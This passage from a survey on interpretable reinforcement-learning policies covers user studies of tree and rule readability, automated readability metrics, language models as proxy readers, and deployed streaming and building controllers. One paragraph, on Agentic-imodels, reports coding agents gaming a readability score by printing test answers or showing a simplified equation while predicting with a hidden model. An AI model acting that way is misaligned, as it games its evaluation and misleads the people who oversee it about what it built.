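Most of these experiments used few inputs. SYMPOL's control tasks have at most eight state variables. The DTPO experiments used at most 27 features, for tic-tac-toe, and Silva and colleagues used 37 for a StarCraft II task, which they simplified by replacing the screen with a prepared list of numbers. Vos and Verwer excluded tasks with images, where each feature is a single pixel. *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) approaches visual tasks by searching for formulas over objects in the scene, so another part of the system has to recognise those objects.

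Even soft trees have shown limits on harder tasks. *MIXRTs* (2022), a paper on teams of agents, reports that soft trees balance performance and readability well on cart-pole and mountain car, but can't keep up their performance on complex multi-agent tasks without becoming less interpretable. They can also perform poorly with a single agent, as on Lunar Lander, where the soft tree scored −124 and the network scored 241.

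Continuous relaxation has not replaced imitation. Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026) note in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* that most research on tree policies still focuses on imitating neural networks.

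## What studies with people show about size and readability

Experiments with readers can check judgements like Vos and Verwer's remark that a 32-leaf tree may be too large to interpret completely. Researchers give people a model of known size, ask them to work something out from it, and record their accuracy and speed. Many studies also ask people which model they prefer or how confident they feel. These opinions are weaker evidence, because a person can like a model without being able to use it correctly.

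### Trees with 3 to 11 leaves

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested trees with 3 to 11 leaves and depths of 2 to 7 on 69 students, data-mining researchers and other IT specialists. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammals and insects, using familiar features such as feathers, legs and a backbone. All 69 participants answered the classification questions, and 52 completed the whole survey.

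| Task | Correct answers | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain which features would have to change to put an animal in another class | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover an unusual property within a class, such as birds that cannot fly | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

To classify an animal, a reader follows one path and can ignore the rest of the tree. The depth of the leaf with the answer therefore had more effect than the total number of leaves. A deeper leaf made people significantly slower in 13 of 18 comparisons, and they rated the question harder in 16 of 18, but they were no less accurate. Extra leaves slowed people only on nontrivial questions. The gap between the two effects was smaller in the checking and discovery tasks, which required people to look at more of the tree.

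The discovery task comes closest to reading a whole model. More than a quarter of the answers were wrong, although the largest tree had only 11 leaves. Data-mining experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%, but the two groups did equally well in the checking task. A tree that its developer finds easy to read may therefore be much harder for other people, depending on what they need to learn from it.

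Participants also rated how easy 11 of the trees were to understand. The average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves, 0.88 with the number of nodes and 0.57 with depth. The correlations for leaves and nodes differed because some trees had tests with three or four answers.

Depth made little difference when the number of leaves stayed the same. Piltaver and colleagues showed people two nine-leaf trees, one of depth 2 and one of depth 4. Only 29% saw more than a slight difference, and about half of those preferred the deeper tree. Depth seems to matter mainly because it lengthens the path to a particular answer.

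Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Interpretability for Different Types of Machine Learning Models*, used a questionnaire to measure how well people understood various models, then fitted a linear regression relating the answers to three structural features. This approach can compare different types of model on one scale, but it assumes that each extra unit of a feature has the same effect at every size.

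### Tables, trees and rules

The same logic can be easier or harder to read depending on its format. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared these three formats using a credit-scoring example. A decision table is a grid that lists combinations of conditions and their outcomes, with exactly one entry for any applicant. The researchers recorded accuracy, time and confidence as business students who had never used any of the formats classified applicants, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent.

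*Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) tested seven levels of size and found that tables gave the best results overall. People tended to take longer on the more complex tasks. In an earlier study by Subramanian and colleagues, however, participants had to follow investment strategies, and trees supported their decisions better than a hierarchical table did. Neither format is clearly best for every task.

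In a rule list, each rule applies only if none of the earlier ones did ("if, else if, else"), whereas each rule in a decision set stands alone. *Visualizing Rule Sets* cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people read decision sets faster and more accurately than rule lists. To know when the tenth rule of a list applies, a reader has to check that none of the first nine does, and a count of rules does not include this work.

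### Which kinds of complexity cost time

Larger models usually have more rules, longer rules and more specialised terms all at once. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied these separately. They hand-wrote decision sets that recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or work out whether a change in the alien's situation would change the recommendation.

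The researchers recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments. They analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions and never took more than five minutes over a question. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change | Medicines | Meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line in the decision set (2 to 10 lines tested) | +1.2 s | +1.0 s |
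| One more term in each line's output (2 to 5 tested) | +2.4 s | +1.6 s |
| One more newly defined concept (1 to 5 tested) | +6.0 s | +5.9 s |
| One more repetition of the input conditions (2 to 5 tested) | +1.9 s | +0.9 s |

A new concept added as much time as five or six extra lines. The effects of repetition were too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference between concepts and lines comes from the study's design, because participants had to use every concept to reach the answer but could skim past lines that didn't apply.

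In a study by Lage and colleagues, people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when conditions appeared in full inside the lines that used them than when the conditions were defined separately as named concepts. The researchers had expected named concepts to help, as they do in a well-organised computer program. Naming concepts can therefore make a policy shorter but slower to read. However, each question gave the rules for a different alien, so participants had little chance to get used to one set. An engineer who works with the same policy for months might well benefit from named concepts.

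None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants that accuracy mattered more than speed and had excluded people who failed the practice questions, so the extra difficulty mainly slowed participants down. Participants did make more mistakes on what-if questions than on simple predictions. In the experiments on length, what-if questions also took 14 to 21 seconds longer, a bigger effect than going from 2 lines to 10.

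### Working through a model by hand

Friedler, Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, compared decision trees with models that require arithmetic. They asked 1,000 online participants to work out the output of a tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three hidden units, and then to give the new output after a small change to one input. The table covers the 930 people who passed a simple addition test and said they had done their best.

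| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. To decide between "yes" and "no", a reader only needs to check whether the total is positive, which is the same work as evaluating one oblique split. More than a third of participants got it wrong, even with an on-screen worksheet that had boxes for each step. An oblique tree may have far fewer nodes than an axis-aligned one, but this result suggests that readers are much more likely to make a mistake at each node. The worksheet also made people calculate the probability, which they didn't need, so a better layout would probably have reduced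 the errors.

Friedler and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to reach each answer. A tree requires three operations for each test on the path and two at the end, so an answer at depth 5 takes 17 operations and one at depth 10 takes 32. As the count increased, people took longer and made more mistakes. Piltaver and colleagues found no such loss of accuracy in classification, but their trees had shorter paths and many of their participants knew the subject.

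Three of the four datasets had slanted boundaries and the researchers set no depth limit, so some of their trees probably had more leaves than any in the animal study. But each question still required following only one path, so the experiment measured how well people trace decisions in a tree, not how well they understand the whole tree.

### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, that tested whether readability helps people use a model well or catch its errors. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear formula that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The screen either showed the formula's coefficients or hid them. All versions gave the same rounded price for nearly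 every apartment, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting its output. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even worse than people who saw no coefficients, apparently because the eight weighted terms confused them.

A pilot for a later experiment suggests that people can memorize a two-term formula. Participants who had seen the formula used on earlier apartments priced a new one close to the model's prediction before seeing that prediction. This is the best evidence from these experiments that people can hold a whole model in mind, as the strict definition of simulatability requires.

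Being able to predict the model did not help participants use it better. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done best to follow it. People who saw the two-feature formula followed it no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model with hidden coefficients, although they reported slightly more confidence in its predictions.

The study also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it far overpriced the apartment. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

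This is probably because the numbers distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. In the third experiment, people first estimated every price without the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, it returned when people saw the model immediately, but a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms largely removed it.

However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this weakness themselves by reading the formula. They saw that it valued bathrooms too highly and designed an apartment to exploit the error. Similarly, Marton and colleagues found a wrong goal in the DistShift tree by studying it and then testing their suspicion. These cases suggest that a readable model is more useful to someone who examines it in advance than to someone who glances at it while making a decision. The experiments covered only linear formulas and members of the public, so the results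 may not hold for trees or trained inspectors.

### Is size a good measure of readability?

The computer scientist Alex Freitas objected to using size as a substitute for comprehensibility in a 2014 position paper, *Comprehensible classification models*. On this view, a larger tree with familiar, meaningful features can be clearer than a smaller one with obscure features. For example, one test in the maize program from Kohler and colleagues subtracts the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen. It counts as one node, but several plain tests might be easier to understand.

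Piltaver and colleagues asked participants to compare pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means that one tree is much more comprehensible than the other.

| Preferred version | Alternative | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured diagram | Plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Shallow branches on the left | Random order | 0.56 |

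Meaningful names mattered almost as much as cutting a tree from ten leaves to four, and the way the tree was drawn mattered more than either. These findings are based on opinions about single pairs of trees, and replacing every name with a meaningless one is an extreme change. In the checking task, where the researchers measured performance, a negative statement slowed people more than extra depth or extra leaves did. Lage and colleagues found that an unfamiliar idea can add more time than several extra lines, which also supports Freitas.

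All 11 trees used the same kind of familiar animal features, so the correlation of 0.97 between leaf count and ratings does not refute the objection. The correlation shows that leaf count works well for comparing small trees on the same subject, but not whether a 20-leaf tree with familiar features is clearer than a 10-leaf tree with unfamiliar ones. To find out, researchers would have to vary size and familiarity independently and measure how well people perform.

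Other research is mixed. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 50 students to compare pairs of models. Piltaver and colleagues cite this study for a negative correlation between complexity and understandability, while Lage and colleagues cite it as evidence that larger models can sometimes be more interpretable. Both can be true, since a general tendency allows exceptions. The evidence supports using leaf counts to compare versions of one tree, such as before and after pruning, but not to compare trees from different tasks or trees that use different kinds of test.

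### Policies one state at a time

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole: a discretised tree, a decision list and a neural network. For each policy, participants had to work out which action it would take in five states. They were significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable and usable.

The researchers had already greatly simplified the network by removing its non-linear functions and reducing its weights to simple values. When participants saw the full network afterwards, they said they would have given up. The study therefore probably understates the tree's advantage over an ordinary network. But it reports only ratings and times, not how often people predicted the action correctly.

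*ReShap* (2026), a paper on readable policies for tasks with many inputs and actions, reports a study in which 50 participants received a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man and had to infer its action over four trials. The researchers recorded accuracy and response time, and asked participants how much they trusted the tree. The researchers chose this tree because it had outscored the neural policy and gave the clearest rules.

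Neither study asked people to predict a whole episode, such as whether the pole would fall or where Ms. Pac-Man would end up, which would be much harder even with a very readable tree. If a person predicted each action with 97.6% accuracy, the rate in Piltaver and colleagues' classification task, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of getting 25 actions in a row right would be about 54% (0.976²⁵), and the chance for 100 actions would be about 9%. The person would also have to work out how each action changes the state, which the policy doesn't describe.

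### Trees with hundreds of nodes

These experiments cover a narrow range of sizes. Piltaver and colleagues' largest trees had 11 leaves and about 20 nodes, Lage and colleagues' longest decision sets had ten lines, and the apartment formula had at most eight features. Costa's five-node trees for cart-pole and maize fall within this range. Costa's Lunar Lander tree, with 19 leaves, is outside it, and the original VIPER tree for Pong has 385 leaves, 35 times as many as Piltaver and colleagues' largest trees.

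Extrapolating these results to trees as large as the Pong tree gives estimates that mean little. At about 1.1 seconds per line, a decision set with one line for each leaf of that tree would add about seven minutes to every question. The data provide no evidence that people would keep their place, or keep trying, for that long. Lage and colleagues excluded anyone who took more than five minutes on a question because they assumed the person had become distracted.

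A large tree also changes the reader's task. With hundreds of nodes, a reader has to scroll or turn pages and remember branches that are out of sight. Piltaver and colleagues limited the size of their trees to keep the text legible, and argued that people rarely use large trees in practice. Readers may cope well up to some size and then fail abruptly, and we cannot find that size by extrapolating a straight line from results for 3 to 11 leaves.

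The problem is less serious for tracing single decisions. The Pong tree needs at most 16 comparisons for any state, not far beyond the ten-test paths in Friedler and colleagues' study, so most people could probably trace a decision with some loss of speed and accuracy. There is no comparable evidence for reading the whole tree. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic, whose trees range from a few leaves to 1,024, say that controlled user studies are still needed to find out how much pruning helps.

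## Automated measures of readability across many policies

A study with people can cover only a few models, because each one takes more participants, time and money. Comparing thousands of policies requires a measurement that a computer can take. It should also work across different kinds of model, which a node count doesn't, since 20 nodes in a tree and 20 weights in a network take different amounts of reading. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) proposed two such measurements and applied them to about 40,000 policies.

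### Time and size as stand-ins

The two measurements correspond to Lipton's two senses of simulatability. The time a computer takes to choose one action is a proxy for the effort of working out a single decision by hand, and the policy's size in bytes is a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

Neither number means much unless every policy has the same form. Normally a program runs a trained policy with one line, such as `action = policy.predict(state)`. That line looks the same for a three-node tree and a large network, and the software library behind it adds delays and shortcuts of its own. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" each policy into plain Python code that does one operation after another. One of their examples is a linear policy for the mountain car, where p is the car's position and v its velocity:

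```
left  =  0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
none  = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
right = −0.763p +  8.237v + 0.054
take the action with the highest score
```

From this form, a reader can see that a decision takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons, and can work out what the policy does. Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, it pushes left when v is below about −0.009, right when v is between there and 0.067, and not at all above 0.067, which is close to the car's top speed of 0.07. The policy therefore mostly pushes the car in the direction it is already moving, as Hein and colleagues' one-symbol formula does.

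On the classic control tasks, folded policies of the same kind got nearly identical scores however many parameters they had, which contradicts the studies in which people found larger trees harder to read. The earlier INTERPRETER experiments by Kohler and colleagues give an idea of how large the distortion can be. Trees with 64 tests took an average of 236 microseconds per decision inside a standard library, and 79 microseconds after the researchers rewrote them as Python programs and merged some redundant branches. By this measure, the policies became three times as readable, although they still made the same decisions.

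Processors and people still differ after unfolding. A processor multiplies 22.592 by −0.009 about as quickly as it compares two numbers, but Friedler and colleagues found that people are slower at arithmetic and make more mistakes. Replacing "v" with "velocity" makes the code longer in bytes, but Piltaver and colleagues' participants strongly preferred meaningful names. The measurements are safest for comparing policies of the same kind with the same naming style.

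Kohler and colleagues defend their method by showing that it leads to the same conclusions as earlier work. Trees are more readable than networks when measured by time, which agrees with user studies, but a small network can be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size, which agrees with Lipton. However, two measures that disagree can support either view, and the researchers did not ask anyone to read these policies. The agreement with earlier work is reassuring, but it doesn't establish how well a difference in microseconds or bytes predicts a difference in human performance.

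### Results for 40,000 policies

The researchers took trained networks from a public collection and distilled them into 15 types of student: a linear policy, five sizes of ordinary tree, five sizes of oblique tree and four sizes of small network. The trees had 4 to 128 nodes. About 35,000 of the students were for eight classic control tasks, 5,000 for four simulated robots and only 400 for four Atari games, so the hardest tasks have the least evidence. For the final comparison, the researchers chose the best student of each type on each task and ran it for 100 new episodes.

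No type of policy offered the best combination of return and readability on every task. A small network offered the best combination on Lunar Lander, by either measure of readability, and a tree did on Pong. Lunar Lander policies could also become somewhat simpler without losing any return.

Only the simpler policies solved Pong. Kohler and colleagues suggest that limiting complexity can help a policy generalise, because a simpler policy has less room to fit accidental patterns in the training data. Poor training is another possible explanation, since the student networks used a library's default training method with a fixed 500 iterations.

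"Solved" means that a policy reached a threshold score, and some thresholds are modest. Fairly readable policies passed the half-cheetah threshold of 3,000, but Ringer and Tokic's teacher scored almost three times that.

The researchers also trained a random forest to predict the readability measurements from features of the task. The number of state variables was the most useful feature, with 81% of the total importance for predicting time and 36% for predicting size. The next most useful feature for predicting time was the length of the teacher's episodes, with 11%.

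Part of this result is arithmetic, because a linear policy has one weight for every pair of state variable and action, however simple a good strategy might be. That makes 6 weights for the mountain car, 120 for Pong and 3,240 for Seaquest. The first layer of a network grows in the same way. The study also had only 16 tasks, so the forest had 16 combinations of task features to learn from. The importance scores describe these policies well but are weak evidence that a task with many inputs needs a complicated policy.

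### The failure on Seaquest

None of the students solved Seaquest, which has 180 state variables and 18 actions. The threshold for solving it was 2,000 points, the lower of the teacher network's score and a human score, so the teacher must have reached it. Kohler and colleagues see the students' failures as support for the claim by Glanois and colleagues that readable policies are hard to compute for tasks with many inputs.

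The small networks and linear policies failed too, so the result isn't specific to trees. It is also based on few attempts. If the 400 Atari policies were spread evenly, about 100 were for Seaquest, compared with more than 4,000 for each classic control task.

The size limit may have caused the trees to fail. A tree with thousands of nodes might pass the threshold, but nobody could read all of it.

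A better tree of the same size might also exist, because CART chooses its splits greedily. In the INTERPRETER experiments on Tennis, for example, single programs of up to 64 nodes could not match the teacher. Kohler and colleagues then distilled two 32-node programs, one for each side of the net, and joined them with a single test of the player's position. The combined program outperformed the single 64-node program, so the greedy learner had failed to find a better tree of about the same size.

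The students received lists of objects and their coordinates instead of pixels, so vision did not cause the failure. But an object list can omit information the policy needs. In Seaquest, the submarine has to surface before it runs out of oxygen, and the INTERPRETER paper warns that a policy cannot learn when to do this if the list leaves out the oxygen level. Even a very large tree could not make up for that omission.

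Programs handle lists of objects better than trees do. If a list has 12 places for enemies and the policy must check whether any enemy is close, a program can check them all with a two-line loop, but a tree needs at least one separate test for each place. The INTERPRETER paper suggests adding loops for this reason.

In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write and repeatedly revise Python programs for three of the four Atari games. These programs also received object lists. The table compares their scores with the thresholds from the distillation study, although the two studies set up the games somewhat differently.

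| Game | State variables in the distillation study | Threshold | Python program's score | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20 | 14 | 21 | 131 |
| Space Invaders | 188 | 680 | 1,200 | 146 |
| Breakout | 452 | 30 | 353 | 125 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,000 | not tested | – |

Breakout has two and a half times as many state variables as Seaquest, but a 125-line program for it scored far above the threshold. A large state therefore doesn't by itself rule out a short policy. However, the researchers gave the language model a good deal of help, including an outline of each program, starter code and written feedback with tips on strategy. They did not test whether people could follow the programs, and the Breakout program has 24 independent paths through its code.

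None of the 15 types of small policy tested on Seaquest was good enough, but all were copied from one kind of teacher with one set of inputs, so a readable policy for the game may still exist. The comparison with Breakout suggests that the number of inputs is probably not the main obstacle.

### Verification time

Kohler and colleagues also checked whether their measurements predict how long it takes to prove something about a policy. For a lunar lander, a useful question is whether it would ever push itself towards the ground when it is close to landing. They generated 500 random questions of this form for each task and timed the ones where the answer was "never", because the software then has to rule out every possible state.

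For neural networks, verification time rose roughly exponentially as the policies became slower and larger, as expected from Barceló and colleagues' hardness results. This is a practical reason to keep a network small even if nobody intends to read it. Random questions are easy to generate in bulk, but they may not resemble the ones that matter for safety.

The researchers left trees out of this test because trees and networks need different verification software. If a tree takes 3 seconds to check and a network takes 600, some of the difference may come from the quality of the two verification programs. The verification times in the VIPER paper have this weakness. Using one general-purpose solver for both wouldn't be entirely fair either, because the network would be checked without the tools designed for networks.

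### Language models as stand-in readers

A language model can do something closer to reading than measuring time or size. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, score a program by how well a model can explain it to another model:

1. One copy of GPT-4 reads the program and explains it in everyday language, without going line by line.
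2. Another copy checks the explanation for programming jargon and asks for a new one if it finds any.
3. A third copy, which sees only the explanation and a description of the programming language, tries to rebuild the program five times.
4. The score is how closely the best of the five rebuilt programs matches the original's behaviour.

The researchers had no human ratings to compare with their scores, so they scored ten ordinary programs for tasks such as finding prime numbers, and ten programs for the same tasks that had won a contest for unreadable code. Every ordinary program scored 1 and every contest program scored 0. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model given the description "it finds the first 100 primes" can write the program without any further explanation.

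A second experiment used 20 policies for a strategy game. The rebuilt policies chose the same action as the originals 94.5% of the time. The researchers then added lines of code that had no effect on the policies. Agreement fell to 86.6% with 10 added lines and to 73.2% with 23, no better than the 73.3% for another policy picked at random from the same set. GPT-4 did much worse when it wrote a policy without an explanation, so the explanations contained useful information about the originals.

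These experiments show that the score can separate clear programs from deliberately confusing ones, but they don't show that it can predict whether people would prefer a 20-leaf or a 50-leaf tree. The method also requires many language model calls, at least seven per policy, or at least 280,000 for a set of 40,000 policies. Bashir and colleagues still regard user studies as the gold standard, and they warn against training a system to maximise their score.

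Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) did optimise a score of this kind in *Agentic-imodels*. They had coding agents invent prediction models and scored each model on its accuracy and on how many questions a language model could answer from its printed description. Some models raised their scores by printing answers to the test questions, and a larger set of new questions exposed many of these. Others printed a simplified equation but used a more precise model to make their predictions, so the printout did not show the actual model. The researchers wanted models that AI agents could read, and they say it is unclear how well the score reflects readability for people.

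A language model may also predict the right answer without using what it has read. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave language models explanations of how a text classifier works and asked them to predict its outputs. Given only the task description and class names, the language models agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets, and adding explanations usually changed little. For one set of biographies, an explanation that linked dentists to teeth and dentistry led to the same average score as one that linked them to professors and scholarships.

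Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. The explanations that scored best in that test revealed which label stood for which class but contained no information about how the classifier worked.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which an automated model approximated human understanding. The paper's own measure is the model's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them, so the score excludes what the model could already do.

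Policies for familiar games need the same precaution. A language model could predict most moves of a Pong tree just by knowing that the paddle should follow the ball. The INTERPRETER paper raises this objection to work in which language models explained policies written as polynomials. A better test would use policies with known oddities, such as the Pong program that checked the opponent's position, and have the language model predict the action in states where the oddity changes it.

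### Explanations from a distilled tree

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for explaining an agent's decisions one at a time. The method distils the agent's behaviour into a tree, extracts the path that leads to the current action, and uses a language model to turn that path into an explanation in ordinary language. The language model is not given the rest of the tree, so the method can work with trees that are too large for people to read.

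In one experiment, simulated agents explored a building and cleared rubble to rescue victims. Some of their moves made sense either as exploration or as part of a rescue. In these ambiguous cases, when the agent was exploring, GPT-4 predicted its next action correctly 90% of the time with the decision path, 5% with a sample of the agent's past states and actions instead, and 30% with neither. For a rescuing agent with a short-term goal, however, accuracy was 40% with the path and 75% with past states and actions. Each percentage comes from only 20 cases.

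People who read the explanations also predicted the agent's future actions more accurately, and found them about as helpful for this as explanations by a human expert. This is more direct evidence of usefulness than any score from a language model. However, people without specialist knowledge struggled to notice invented facts in the explanations. The tree is also only a copy of the agent, so an explanation can describe the path through the tree perfectly and still be wrong about why the agent acted.

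### Having a model read a 10,000-node tree

The half-cheetah tree from the VIPER experiments has 9,757 nodes, far more than a person will read, but a language model could read it and answer questions about it. Weng (2026) makes a related argument in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, that hand-written rules were often useful but took too much work to maintain until coding agents could do it.

Some evidence suggests that language models can work with long policies. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write programs for 12 competitive games and improve them after watching matches. The best agent reached first place against archived human programs in six games. In another game, an agent's program grew to more than 470 lines and rose from 41st place to second. Many of its edits are easy to understand on their own, such as a penalty for sending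 several miners to the same mine. But other edits dropped the program to 43rd and 46th place, which the agent discovered only by playing matches. The agents could improve long programs, but they couldn't reliably predict the effect of every change.

Working on a program is also different from describing it accurately to a person. The ordinary trees in Singh and colleagues' tests had 8 or 20 leaves, while the half-cheetah tree had 4,879, so their results are weak evidence of how reliable a description of the larger tree would be.

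The language model's summary does not make the tree readable to people who simply believe it. They are now trusting the language model, which they can't follow either. The summary might leave out a rare but dangerous branch, or describe how a half-cheetah ought to run instead of how this tree makes it run.

Simple software can still check many claims about the tree exactly, which is an important advantage over a large neural network. Suppose the language model reports that the policy never pushes the back leg forward when the body leans past a certain angle. A short program can look for exceptions in every leaf that covers such a state, which is at most 4,879 leaves. People then have to trust only that program for the claim, although they still depend on the language model to notice claims worth making.

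Bashir and colleagues' rebuilding test can check the summary for omissions. A second model could write a new policy from the summary alone, and researchers could run it on the half-cheetah. If it earned the same return as the tree, they could use and read this shorter policy instead of the tree. If the robot fell over, the summary would be missing something needed to control it.

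## Reports from deployed systems and from language models built to be readable

Engineers have tried readable policies for video players, data centres and office buildings, where a policy has to fit existing equipment and somebody has to maintain it. Most published tests used simulators or test networks, although one ran for weeks in a university building.

### Video streaming and network traffic

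A streaming service cuts each video into chunks of a few seconds and stores every chunk at several bitrates. For each chunk, the player picks a bitrate based on the recent download speed, the amount of video waiting in its buffer and similar measurements. Jia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, give the usual score for one chunk as

```
bitrate − 4.3 × seconds of stalling − change in bitrate since the last chunk
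```

with bitrates in megabits per second. The highest bitrate in these tests was 4.3, so one second of stalling cancels out a chunk at the best quality.

Pensieve is a neural network that learned to choose video bitrates by reinforcement learning. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents Metis, which copies such networks into decision trees with VIPER's procedure and then prunes the trees. A tree for Pensieve could have up to 1,000 leaves, but one pruned to 200 leaves scored less than 0.6% below the network. For AuTO, a neural network that schedules traffic in data centres, the drop in performance was under 2%. Each conversion took less than 40 seconds.

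The clearest gains were in speed, and they do not depend on anyone reading the tree. AuTO needed 62 milliseconds per decision, by which time short transfers had finished. The tree was about 27 times faster, so it could schedule 33% more transfers individually for one type of traffic. In a web browser on a 1.2 megabit-per-second connection, Pensieve's neural network added 9.4 seconds to the page's loading time, compared with 0.06 seconds for the tree.

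Meng and colleagues diagrammed the top four levels of their 200-leaf tree, which hold at most 15 of its 199 tests. Unlike existing hand-written methods, the top two levels test the bitrate of the previous chunk. This led the researchers to redesign the neural network so that the previous bitrate fed directly into its output layer, and the new network scored 5.1% higher on test data.

They also noticed that Pensieve hardly ever chose two of the six bitrates. On a steady 3 Mbps connection, the best policy is to choose 2.85 Mbps every time, which scores 2.85 per chunk. Pensieve chose it 0.4% of the time and otherwise switched between 1.85 and 4.3 Mbps. A player that alternated between those two on every chunk would average 3.075 before penalties, but each switch subtracts 2.45, leaving 0.625 per chunk.

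The tree copied this fault. The researchers corrected it by repeating examples of the neglected bitrates in the training data and fitting a new tree, rather than editing the old one. The new tree scored about 1% higher than the original network. Anyone could have found the fault without a tree by counting the network's choices, but the tree made the repair faster, since refitting it takes seconds and retraining the network takes hours or days.

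### Editing a streaming tree by hand

Jia and colleagues tried editing a tree directly. They made the tree with PiTree, an earlier method for turning neural networks for streaming into trees, and it had 31 leaves, a depth of 8 and 14 different features. It was trained on data from slow connections averaging 1.3 megabits per second, and it was too slow to move up to higher bitrates on 5G connections averaging 347 megabits per second. They removed one test and made the tree choose the top bitrate whenever a particular input passed a threshold.

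| Network | Simple buffer rule | Planning method | Original tree | Edited tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow connections | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 5G | 3.99 | 4.12 | 3.81 | 3.77 |

The edit made the tree slightly worse on both networks. The researchers could read every test and knew what they wanted to change, but they did not foresee the effect. They blame the complexity of the tree, which has almost three times as many leaves as the largest tree in Piltaver and colleagues' study. A single failed edit is weak evidence that complexity was the cause, because the same people might have misjudged a change to a smaller tree.

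ComTree is a method for finding a decision tree that is easier to understand. It first reduces 704,661 possible yes/no features to between 40 and 60, then lists the near-optimal trees up to depth 6. The analysis covered about 160,000 trees, nearly all with 19 to 21 leaves. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared candidates in pairs, and the method dropped a tree when both rated it harder to understand. The selected tree used only three features: the buffer, the last bitrate and the last download speed.

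A language model then adapted three trees to 5G: this winner, the tree with the best objective value and a PiTree tree. The winner did best after editing, scoring 4.16, just above the planning method's 4.12. But no engineer judged or edited any tree in this experiment, and the three trees differed in size, features and starting performance. The rankings were also unstable. When two runs were compared, only half of the 64 candidates ranked within ten positions of their place in the other run.

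### Heating and cooling buildings

The best field evidence comes from Carleton University in Canada, where Bursill, O'Brien and Beausoleil-Morrison (2020), in *Multi-zone field study of rule extraction control*, tested extracted rules in real rooms. The starting point was model predictive control, which repeatedly predicts how a room will respond to different settings and chooses the best ones. The researchers ran it in 27 rooms and fitted decision trees to its inputs and outputs, with separate trees for heating and cooling. Bursill's thesis, *An Approach to Data-Driven Sensing and Predictive Supervisory Control for Commercial Buildings*, reports the energy savings from four weeks of testing per method in each season:

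| Season | Predictive control | Extracted rules |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 42% | 27% |
| Heating | 18% | 33% |

In the heating season, the rules saved far more than the controller they came from. Rules can outperform their source if they smooth out its errors, but differences in weather or in how people used the rooms could also produce a gap of this size over a few weeks. The results support Bursill's conclusion that the two methods saved comparable amounts, but they don't show which method is better.

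The main practical benefit reported was easier installation, since the rules were simple to program and took only a few dozen lines of code in the building's existing controllers. A technician could plausibly read that much code too, though that was not the reported advantage.

Simulations also suggest that simple rules can perform almost as well as the neural controllers they replace. Razzano, Brandi and colleagues (2025), in *Rule extraction from deep reinforcement learning controller and comparative analysis*, replaced a neural controller for a ventilation system with three regression trees, one for each setting it adjusted. With the trees, the system used 3% more electricity than with the network, but less than with two standard industry control sequences. Razzano and colleagues also describe a study of smart windows in which the extracted rules matched the original controller's signal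 only 60–65% of the time but performed within about 1% of it, so agreement with the original controller was a poor predictor of performance, as in the VIPER experiments.

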